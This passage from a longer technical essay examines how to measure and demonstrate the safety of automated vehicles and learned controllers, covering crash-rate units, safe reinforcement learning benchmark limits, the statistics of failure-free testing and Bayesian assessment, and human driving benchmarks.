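Inverting a rate can also mislead. "One million miles per crash" means the same as "one crash per million miles", but equal differences in miles per crash can be different percentage reductions in crash rate. Scanlon and colleagues give an example that Waymo repeats in its account of the checklist. One automated system drives 1,000,000 miles per crash where the human benchmark is 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where the benchmark is 250,000. Both exceed their benchmark by 250,000 miles per crash, so they seem to have improved on human drivers equally. But the first has 1 crash per million miles compared with 1.33 for human drivers, or 25% fewer, while the second has 2 compared with 4, or 50% fewer.

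The number of crashes over a given distance is proportional to crashes per mile, so equal gains in miles per crash do not prevent equal numbers of crashes. Drivers misjudge fuel savings in the same way when they compare miles per gallon. Improving from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves far more fuel over a given distance than improving from 40 to 50.

Rates per mile can also be added. If a fleet has 5 minor and 10 serious crashes per million miles, it has 15 crashes per million miles. Miles per crash can't be added this way. The same fleet drives 200,000 miles per minor crash and 100,000 per serious crash, but about 67,000 miles per crash of either kind. Averaging miles per crash can also mislead. If one van crashes every 1,000,000 miles, another crashes every 100,000, and both drive equally far, the average of the two figures is 550,000 miles, but the pair will have a crash about every 182,000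 miles.

### Crashes and crashed vehicles

The numerator of a rate needs as much care as the denominator. Official statistics often count crashes, while the operator of an automated fleet counts how many times one of its own vehicles was in a crash. Waymo explains the difference with two human drivers who each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed, which is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

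If an automated car drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, its operator records one crashed vehicle in 100 miles. Comparing this with the human drivers' 0.5 crashes per 100 miles makes the automated car look twice as dangerous, although it crashed as often as each of them did.

The gap is nearly as wide in national figures. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That makes 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that drove like the average American would therefore look almost 80% worse than average if its operator compared its rate with the national rate for crashes instead of the one for crashed vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues consider matching units a required step.

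Counting injured people per mile creates a new distortion for a growing fleet, although Waymo grants that it is a reasonable measure of the harm crashes do to a whole population. Suppose the collision between the two cars injures one person in each. If only one of the cars belongs to the fleet, the operator counts two injured people in 100 miles. If both do, the operator counts the same two people in 200 miles, so the fleet's injury rate is half as high even though the driving is no safer.

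## What failure rates reinforcement learning research accepts

Reinforcement learning researchers usually limit the average penalty for unsafe behavior per episode. A robot can meet the customary limit even if, in every episode, it touches something it should avoid. Other researchers limit the probability of failure, and they commonly require a policy to be safe 90% to 99.9% of the time. Both limits are many orders of magnitude looser than those for aircraft and trains, but the failures are also usually far milder.

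### A budget for unsafe steps

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is a decision problem in which a policy earns rewards and also incurs costs, which it has to keep under a limit. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation, the action and chance. The algorithm still looks for the highest expected return, but only among policies that satisfy

E[ c(x₀, a₀) + c(x₁, a₁) + … + c(x_T−1, a_T−1) ] ≤ d,

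where c is the cost of each step and d is the limit. A problem can have several kinds of cost, each with its own limit.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) as the standard framework for keeping learning systems safe during training. They also built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding obstacles. OpenAI presented it in a 2019 announcement, *Safety Gym*, as a standardized way to compare algorithms. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) listed it among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning.

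In the benchmark tasks, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Depending on the task, unsafe behaviour includes touching a pillar, moving a fragile vase or entering a hazard, which is a circle on the ground with no physical effect. The total cost is therefore the number of unsafe steps, not the number of accidents, so a robot that stays in a hazard for 30 steps incurs a cost of 30.

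Ray and colleagues let the designer choose d. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor with more robots and tasks, set d to 25 in all its tests. An episode usually lasts 1,000 steps, so the robot can spend up to 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe.

A robot can meet this limit on expected cost by spending 25 steps in a hazard in every episode, or by spending one whole episode in forty inside a hazard and staying clear in the other 39. Unsafe contact occurs in 100% of episodes in the first case and 2.5% in the second. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that such a limit treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

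Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to 0.001 would guarantee that at most one episode in 1,000 contains any, because the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number. The customary limit is 25, which is 25,000 times as large.

Many algorithms exceed even this limit. Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms on a task called PointGoal1, in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. Four of the eight exceeded the limit. One was PPO-Lagrangian, a common method that raises the penalty for cost while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. Its average cost was 37.6, compared with 48.2 for the same algorithm without a limit. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in six of 20 navigation tasks. A low cost can also mean that the robot barely attempted the task. A four-legged robot trained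 with PPO-Lagrangian to reach goals incurred no cost, but earned only 5% of the reward it earned without a limit.

### Limits on the probability of failure

Peng, Mu and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, trained a policy to make a simulated car follow another closely. The policy had to keep a gap of more than 2 metres for 8 seconds (80 steps of 0.1 seconds). The required probability of doing so was 90% in one experiment and 99.9% in another. The trained policies kept the gap in 90.28% and 99.88% of runs, so the second fell slightly short.

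If violations arrive at a constant rate, a car that just meets the 99.9% limit over each 8-second period will come too close about once every two hours. At the 90% limit, it will do so about every 76 seconds.

The autonomous racing car mentioned earlier had a 5% limit on its failure probability, which falls between these two. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, allowed a 20% chance of an unsafe event within the period that the controller looks ahead. They tried four tolerances on a simulated robot arm and found that 20% gave the best balance between safety and performance. Tightening the tolerance to 5% reduced the average cost per step only from 0.0032 to 0.0028, and the arm did its task less well. They chose the tolerance that made the algorithm work well, whereas a regulator's tolerable rate is a judgement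 about harm.

### A certified bound of one half

In September 2026, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar reported a statistical guarantee for three PPO-Lagrangian controllers in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. They mainly study how to certify image classifiers and used the controllers to test an extension of their method, so the result does not show the best achievable safety. The task was SafetyPointGoal2, a version of the goal task with more hazards and vases the robot must not touch.

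Khilji and colleagues trained each controller for 10 million steps. During the tests, a program drew random variations on the controller's chosen action and checked them with a simple rule before the robot moved. They drew the variations in two ways, which gave six combinations of controller and method. They fixed 256 random seeds in advance, each determining a starting layout, and ran every combination once on each seed. A run counted as safe if the robot incurred no cost before it reached its first goal, or within 500 steps if it reached none.

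Between 45 and 69 of the 256 runs incurred a cost, depending on the combination, or 18% to 27%. To get a lower bound on the probability of a safe run, they subtracted a margin for chance from the observed share:

lower bound = (safe runs ÷ 256) − √(ln(6 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 256)) ≈ (safe runs ÷ 256) − 0.13.

The worst combination had 187 safe runs, so its bound is 0.73 − 0.13 = 0.60. The best had 211, for a bound of 0.69. The 6 in the formula accounts for computing six bounds at once, and the probability that any of them is wrong is at most 0.001. The final guarantee also covers small deliberate shifts in the proposed actions, which lowers the bounds to between 0.56 and 0.66. Khilji and colleagues could certify, with 99.9% confidence, that every combination was more likely than not to complete a safe run.

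The number of runs also limited the bound, which under this formula would have been only 87% even if all 256 runs had been safe. The bound applies to the average over those 256 seeds, not to other layouts.

In most of the safe runs, the robot ran out of time. It reached a goal without incurring a cost in only 59 to 107 of the 256 runs. In an earlier study, Khilji and colleagues had counted only such runs as successes and could not certify a success probability of 0.5. They chose the weaker definition after a pilot with 16 seeds, and specified the final 256 before testing. They disclose all of this. The bound is valid for the event they chose, but that event is closer to avoiding collisions for a while than to completing the task safely.

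### Trials on physical robots

Chen and colleagues also tested their method on two real robots, each of which made 50 attempts. A robot arm had to pick a tomato without hitting other tomatoes or a moving obstacle that represented a person. A humanoid robot had to reach for a fruit with a natural posture.

The arm averaged 0.24 collisions per attempt and the humanoid 0.28, or 12 and 14 collisions in total. With PPO, which has no safety limit, the totals were 180 and 50. The method therefore prevented most collisions, but it also reduced task success. The arm succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 86% with PPO, and the humanoid in 50%, compared with 64%. Chen and colleagues describe their method's violations in simulation as nearly zero, but on the real machines it averaged about one collision every four attempts.

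Many simulated evaluations use fewer than these 50 attempts per task. Chen and colleagues averaged their simulated results over 20 episodes, and Ji and colleagues used ten evaluation iterations. Ten episodes without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of one in four at 95% confidence.

### Seven to ten orders of magnitude

The table below converts these figures to rates per hour and compares them with the rates for roads, rail and aviation. The last column shows how many factors of ten separate each rate from the Concorde standard's limit for a whole aircraft's systems, 10⁻⁷ per hour.

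| Figure | Event | Rate per hour | Orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium budget | One unsafe step | 900 | 10 |
| Car following, 90% limit | Gap of 2 metres or less | 47 | 9 |
| Physical robots, observed | Collision | 14 to 17 | 8 |
| SafetyPointGoal2, observed | First unsafe step | At least 13 to 19 | 8 |
| Car following, 99.9% limit | Gap of 2 metres or less | 0.45 | 7 |
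| Human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco | Injury crash | 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| The delivery van's limit | Crash that kills or seriously injures | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 |
| All system failures of an aircraft | Catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| One aircraft failure condition or railway function | Catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ | −2 |

The conversion assumes that steps in the two Safety-Gymnasium rows last a tenth of a second, as the van's do. Shorter steps would make those hourly rates higher. The SafetyPointGoal2 figure also assumes that every run lasted the full 500 steps. Many ended sooner, so the true rate is higher. The figure for physical robots assumes one minute per attempt, and the road figure assumes 20 miles per hour.

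The reinforcement learning figures are seven to ten orders of magnitude above the limit for a whole aircraft and nine to twelve above the limit for a single failure condition. They are roughly four to seven orders of magnitude above human drivers' rate of injury crashes. But the rows count very different events, ranging from entering a painted circle, which hurts nobody, to a catastrophic aircraft failure, which kills at least two people.

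We can allow for this by asking how rarely a violation would have to turn into a catastrophe. At the 99.9% limit, the following car comes too close 0.45 times an hour. It would meet the van's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour only if fewer than one in about 2 million of these violations ended in a death or serious injury. For the SafetyPointGoal2 controllers, it would have to be at most one in 65 million. Someone would have to measure how often violations cause such harm before using a benchmark score as evidence that a vehicle is safe.

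### What the researchers can say in reply

Researchers can fairly answer that they chose these limits to compare algorithms, not to license machines. Frequent violations let them do this with few runs. If two algorithms produced one violation in a billion episodes and one in ten billion, nobody could tell them apart with a few dozen runs. With a limit of 25, the differences are easy to see. On a task in which a simulated car presses buttons, Ji and colleagues measured an average cost of 399 for ordinary PPO and 12 for PPO-Lagrangian.

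The simulated cost also represents no real harm. Ray and colleagues say safety concerns are minimal in simulation, and describe their obstacles as inspired by practical robotics problems rather than exact simulations of them. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer well to complex, safety-critical applications. But Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym because they expected researchers to move towards training in the real world, where a violation can hurt someone.

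Makers of real machines can also add safeguards around a learned policy, such as the van's emergency brake. These help a great deal, but if the policy caused 0.45 emergencies an hour, the brake would have to fail no more than once in about 2 million demands. That is more than 200 times as strict as the limit of one in 10,000 for SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level. Two of the evaluations already included a safeguard. Chen and colleagues corrected unsafe actions before their robots carried them out, and Khilji and colleagues checked each proposed action, though only with a rough rule.

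These replies explain why a benchmark can use a loose limit, but not how a designer should choose a strict one. Ray and colleagues argue that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the limit d corresponds to this point. A limit of 25 unsafe steps cannot be such a point if the steps stand for contact with people, because 20 would plainly be better.

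It is also unclear whether the algorithm that performs best at percent-level failure rates would still perform best at one failure in 10 million hours. An algorithm might halve the van's everyday scrapes without making its policy any less likely to mistake a pushchair for a shadow in certain lighting. Researchers would have to measure the rare failures directly to find out, which takes far more than 256 runs.

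## How much operation without failure shows a rate

Testers can put an upper limit on a failure rate without seeing a failure, as the van's makers did after 3,000 trips without one. The length of such a *failure-free test* depends mainly on the limit. A thousand delivery vans could check a limit of one catastrophe in 1,000 trips within an hour, but they would need about three centuries to check a limit of one in a billion.

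### The rule of three

Suppose each trip ends in catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trips in a row end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that p is below some limit, the makers choose n so that a van exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. It also gives the 95% upper limit on p after n trials without failure, which is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 because ln 0.01 is −4.605.

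| Limit on p | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

Lowering the limit by a factor of ten makes the test ten times as long. The exact calculation gives a tighter bound than the general-purpose formula that Khilji and colleagues applied to their 256 runs. At their confidence level, 256 safe runs out of 256 would support a safe-run probability of at least 96.7%, compared with 87% under their formula.

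When exposure is measured in hours or miles, testers use the *Poisson distribution*, which describes how many events occur when they arrive independently at a constant rate λ. Over an exposure t, the average number of events is λt and the chance of none is e^(−λt). Setting that chance to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3 ÷ λ. At the van's limit of 10⁻⁸ catastrophes per mile, t is 300 million miles without a catastrophe, or about six years of driving for 1,000 vans.

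The test therefore has to last long enough for a van at the limit to cause three catastrophes on average. This makes it hard to pass, even for a van that is safer than the limit requires. A van twice as safe would cause 1.5 catastrophes on average during the test and has only a 22% chance of causing none. A van ten times as safe has a 74% chance. To have a 95% chance of passing, a van would have to be almost sixty times as safe.

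### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to automated cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level 64 million death-free miles would be enough.

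Injuries are far easier to test for because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives about 3.9 million miles without an injury. The figures for deaths and injuries are approximate, partly because one crash can kill or injure several people, so the events are not independent.

Measuring the rate takes far more driving than putting a limit on it. With a count of x deaths, random variation is about √x, so the relative error shrinks only as 1/√x. To know the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, testers need

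x = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that, at the human fatality rate, it would take 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, or about 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Nobody would run such a test as a condition for selling the cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it could be impossible to measure the safety of automated cars accurately until a great many of them are on the roads. The public would then bear the risk while the evidence accumulated.

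### When failures occur during the test

One catastrophe doesn't make it impossible to show the limit, but it lengthens the test. If the makers want to allow for k catastrophes, they look for an exposure at which a van at the limit would have k or fewer only 5% of the time. For one catastrophe, with m standing for λt, the equation is

e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05,

which gives m = 4.74 in place of 3.

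| Catastrophes seen | Value of m at 95% confidence | Miles to show the van's limit | Observed rate as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300 million | 0% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474 million | 21% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 630 million | 32% |
| 5 | 10.51 | 1.05 billion | 48% |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.70 billion | 59% |

After one catastrophe, the makers can claim to meet the limit only if the van's observed rate is at most about a fifth of it. This fraction rises as the number of catastrophes grows, because chance has proportionally less effect on larger counts.

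The makers have to choose how many catastrophes to permit before they start the test. Suppose they plan on 300 million miles without a catastrophe, see one, and decide to carry on to 474 million. A van with a catastrophe rate exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing is about 7.6% instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise that chance again.

### Showing an improvement over a benchmark

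A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, so it has only a 9% chance of driving that far without one. This makes it hard to prove even that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. To show reliably that it is safer, it has to drive until the difference between the deaths it causes and those human drivers would have caused is too large to attribute to chance.

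Kalra and Paddock calculated how far that is, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give the answer as 4.97 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause 54 deaths on average and the safer fleet 43. Random variation in a count of 43 is about 6.6, and a one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 times that far above the count, which is just enough to cover the gap of 11. In general,

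n = r × (1.645 ÷ (H − r))²,

where H is the human rate and r the fleet's true rate. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so halving a small advantage roughly quadruples the miles.

With 4.97 billion miles, the fleet still has only about a 50% chance of passing, because the expected result is right at the passing threshold. By the same approximation, an 80% chance would take about 11 billion miles.

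### A test lasting a million years

Aviation requires even longer tests. Butler and Finelli considered a system that just meets the flight-control limit of one failure in ten billion hours, and calculated how long testers running several copies at once would expect to wait for a single failure.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
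| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that fault-tolerant systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies. A single failure also gives a very poor estimate of the rate. A failure-free test at 95% confidence would take three times as long as the waits in the table, so 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at SIL 4 but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Demonstrating the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for a function that works continuously would take 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years on one machine. A test laboratory might manage the 30,000 failure-free demands needed to demonstrate the limit for a function that acts on demand, which is one failure in 10,000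 demands.

### Extrapolating from repaired bugs

Programmers usually test a program by running it until it fails, repairing the fault and running it again, so its failure rate tends to fall. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this improvement and uses the curve to estimate the failure rate of the latest version. If the curve could be reliably extrapolated far enough, makers could claim a rate much lower than any they had observed.

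Butler and Finelli tried this on the program that still failed on 0.077% of its inputs after six repairs. Each repair divided the failure probability by about four, so the probabilities fall roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control limit of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 107 trillion inputs, which would take 340,000 years on average at ten inputs a second.

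Across the six programs in the experiment, the calculated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also tried a much easier case, in which the program receives one input a minute and testers run it 1,000 times faster than real time. Finding the last bug would still take between 19 and 66 years. Extrapolation saves little testing because programmers must find rare bugs before they can repair them. These calculations also assume that the straight line holds for rates that nobody has observed.

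Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same slowdown in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Programmers tend to find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

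### Independent trials and realistic conditions

Test trips have to be independent of each other and resemble the trips the van will make in service. Some can be more dangerous than others, as long as the test includes each kind in the same proportion as in service.

Trips on the same day share the same weather and light, so they may not be independent. Suppose the van is perfectly safe except on one day in a hundred, when low sun blinds its cameras and one trip in ten ends in catastrophe. Its average rate is one in 1,000 trips. If the makers test it with one trip a day on 3,000 days, it has a 5% chance of a clean record, as the rule assumes. If they run 100 trips a day for 30 days, they have a 74% chance of missing the dangerous days altogether and seeing no catastrophe, about the same chance as with 300 trips on separate days.

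A test that leaves out some conditions can be even more misleading. Suppose 5% of the van's trips in service will be in snow and the test contains none. Three thousand trips without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate for the other 95%, but the van could crash on every snowy trip and the test would not have shown it. The overall rate could be as high as about 5%, fifty times the limit the makers thought they had shown. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could not correct for such a difference, because nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on a program.

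### Evidence from an earlier version

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. Most growth models treat every repair as successful or average out the setbacks, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

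Retraining a learned policy is an especially drastic change because it can adjust the whole network at once. Training meant to improve how the van recognizes pushchairs could also alter how it behaves at roundabouts. If the makers update the policy every month, a fleet of 1,000 vans drives only about 4 million miles on each version. A month without a catastrophe then supports a limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per mile, which is 75 times looser than the required limit. However long they continue with monthly updates, the fleet will not drive enough miles on any single version to show that it meets the required limit.

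Suppose the van causes a catastrophe just before the end of its 300 million miles. If the makers leave the policy unchanged, they need another 174 million miles without a catastrophe. If they correct the fault, the van is probably safer, but strictly it is a new system and they must start again from zero. When a reactor's protection system fails a test, nuclear engineers repair it and start again with a new sequence of demands.

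In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 528 occasions when a human driver took over from a Waymo test car during 51 months of testing. The best models gave a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. Zhao and colleagues recommend these models for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe. The latest update could have made the car far worse, and the estimate would not change until the next failure. Takeovers are also a poor measure of danger, since a nervous driver may take over unnecessarily and an inattentive one may miss a real hazard.

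### What prior knowledge can save

Makers have usually run a car in simulation and checked parts of its design before its first test mile, but the rule of three does not use this evidence. In *Bayesian inference*, an assessor expresses such knowledge as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revises these probabilities as test results come in. A Bayesian confidence of 95% is the assessor's own probability that the limit holds, so it means something different from the confidence level used so far.

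Few assessors have enough evidence to justify a complete prior. When a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the details of the prior that they had to make up. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor specifies only the part of the prior they can defend. The method then finds the lowest confidence given by any complete prior consistent with that part.

Zhao and colleagues used it to revisit the 275 million miles. Their assessor believes two things:

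- There is a 90% probability that the car's fatality rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundred times lower than the human rate.
- The rate is certainly not below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre or an engine can fail however well the car drives.

The assessor states nothing about how the remaining 10% is distributed. In the worst case, all of it lies just above the human rate, and the 90% lies exactly at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Let θ be the prior probability that the car has reached the lower rate ε, and let p be the human rate. The clean miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers are then

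n = ln[ 19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ ] ÷ (p − ε),

where 19 is 0.95 ÷ 0.05. With θ = 0.9, this gives 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues also give the figure for θ = 0.1, and the other two rows of the table follow from the same formula.

| Prior probability that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Clean miles for 95% confidence that it is no worse than they are |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
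| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

In this example, no amount of driving without failure can support a claimed failure rate below 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, because the assessor has stated no belief that the car is safer than that.

### How much of the conclusion comes from the prior

The last row of the table is open to the objection that its prior assumes most of the conclusion. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is already at least 90% confident that it is no worse than they are. The 69 million miles only raise this to 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no test. The prior is also a much stronger claim than the conclusion. Showing with 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer would take about 21 billion miles of failure-free driving.

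Zhao and colleagues can answer that evidence for the prior need not come from driving. A car may have a simple safety subsystem, with no machine learning, that can stop the car. Engineers can verify this subsystem by conventional methods and look up how often similar subsystems verified the same way later proved faulty. Simulated driving without failures would add some confidence too.

Ordinary statistics has the same problem. An assessor who considers every fatality probability per mile from 0 to 1 equally likely needs the same 275 million miles as Kalra and Paddock, to within one mile. But before any driving, that prior gives the car only about a one-in-92-million chance of being as safe as a human driver, which few engineers would accept as describing what they know. Conservative Bayesian inference at least states the assumption openly, so others can dispute it, and it requires more miles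 than the rule of three when the assessor's prior is weak.

This reply defends the inference but doesn't supply the prior. Zhao and colleagues conceded in 2019 that supporting strong enough priors for automated vehicles "remains an unsolved problem". The saving is most credible for a car with a verified backup that can prevent accidents on its own. A figure of 90% would be hard to justify for a van that depended entirely on its learned policy.

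### After a fatality or an update

A strong prior greatly increases the mileage needed after a failure. Zhao and colleagues calculated that after one death, the assessor with the 90% prior needs 3.88 billion miles to claim a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, while the assessor who considers all probabilities equally likely needs 1.15 billion. After 43 deaths, a claim of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ takes 78.9 billion miles for the first assessor and 6.4 billion for the second. They also compare the 78.9 billion with Kalra and Paddock's 4.97 billion, but that comparison is unfair because 4.97 billion miles was enough only for the looser claim that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

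By the same method, one death raises the distance needed to claim a rate no worse than the human one from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion in total. The ordinary calculation with one failure requires only 435 million. The total is so high because of the lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵, which has no effect on the result while the record is clean. After a death, the worst case puts the 90% at that limit, where a death within a billion miles would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is less safe than the assessor hoped. With a lower limit of 10⁻¹², the total would be about 920 million miles.

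Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a car that changes. Suppose an old version has driven 69 million clean miles, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse. At 100% confidence, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no further driving. At 99%, it needs about 19 million clean miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the old version's total. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city and the assessor has the same confidence that the roads there are no harder.

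The old version began its test with a 90% chance of being extremely safe, while the new one has only a link to the old one. This explains the 80% result, even though the assessor seems to know more about the new version than about the old one at the start of its test. If the link fails, a worst-case assessor has to suppose that the old version was excellent and the new one is not, and no amount of driving by the old version can rule that out. A maker who wants to reuse old miles therefore needs strong evidence that each update does no harm.

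### Doubt about whether trials are independent

The results so far assume that a failure in one mile does not change the probability of a failure in the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt this. It models a series of trials with two probabilities, that a trial fails and that a failure follows a failure. The trials are independent if the two are equal, and failures cluster if the second is higher. The assessor states a probability that failures cluster, and the method again gives the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's statements.

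Even a small doubt about whether failures are independent can eventually make a long clean record count against a system. Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 trials. A good system fails independently once in 100,000 trials, on average. A second system just misses the requirement, but its failures are so strongly clustered that every trial has the same outcome as the first. This second system has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, whether the test lasts a hundred trials or a million, while the good system has only about a 0.005% chance of completing a million trials without a failure. A longer clean record is therefore stronger evidence for the second system over the good one, and the assessor's confidence that the requirement is met rises for a while and then falls towards zero.

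Something like this extreme clustering can occur in practice if every test input was easy or the test procedure missed every failure. A van tested only on routes without difficult junctions could have a clean record of any length.

A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper limit on a system's failure probability. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper limit on its failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% probability that failures cluster, the limit rises to one in ten.

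Confidence holds up better for a system simple enough that it could have no faults, such as the protection system of a nuclear reactor. A perfect system can run for any length of time without failing, so confidence no longer collapses, but it has a ceiling. With a 70% prior probability that the system is perfect and a 5% probability of clustering, the ceiling is about 93%, so no amount of testing can raise confidence to 95%. Salako and Zhao do not think anyone can expect perfection from an automated car, which relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

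A few isolated failures can help show a rate. If a system sometimes fails and then recovers, the first trial can't have determined the outcomes of all the others, which rules out the most pessimistic explanation. Confidence can then approach 100% with enough failure-free driving, provided the assessor's initial belief in clustering was not too strong. Each further failure still greatly increases the amount of driving required.

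These are all worst cases that an assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out. An assessor who could defend a fuller prior might reach a much less pessimistic result. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to find other evidence against the pessimistic explanations, preferably before testing begins. The van's makers could check that the test routes contain the hazards of real service and that their records include every crash, because driving more miles on the same routes would not show either.

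## Human drivers as the benchmark for automated driving

A regulator setting a limit for the delivery van could start with how often people who drive vans now crash. The *human benchmark* is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Requiring the van to be "at least as safe as a human driver" applies to roads the principle behind the Concorde and rail figures, that a new machine should be no more dangerous than what it replaces. Human drivers crash often enough for analysts to measure their rate well, but analysts have to decide which crashes, roads and drivers to count.

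### The death rate on American roads

In the first half of 2026, 1.02 people died on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles, according to an early estimate in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November press release by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The rate was 1.05 in the first half of 2025, but NHTSA (2026) estimated 1.10 for that whole year, so the full-year rate for 2026 may also be higher than the half-year rate. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, by the non-profit National Safety Council, gives a rate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026, but the council also counts deaths off public roads and deaths up to a year after a crash.

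Converting the rate to hours requires an average speed. At 30 miles per hour,

1.02 × 10⁻⁸ × 30 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving.

An average speed of 20 or 40 miles per hour would give 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving. Airlines had about 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ fatal accidents per flight hour in 2021–2025, about a third of the road death rate, but one airline accident can kill hundreds of people. The 394 deaths on board in 2025 amount to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, roughly 17 times the road rate. If the average flight carries 130 people, each person's risk is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, far below that of someone in a car.

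### Building a benchmark for one fleet

The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets. Waymo uses a method that its researchers Scanlon, Chen and Kusano developed with colleagues in papers from 2024 and 2025. They start with police crash records and mileage data for the counties where the company operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways. They then divide the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven to get the human rate.

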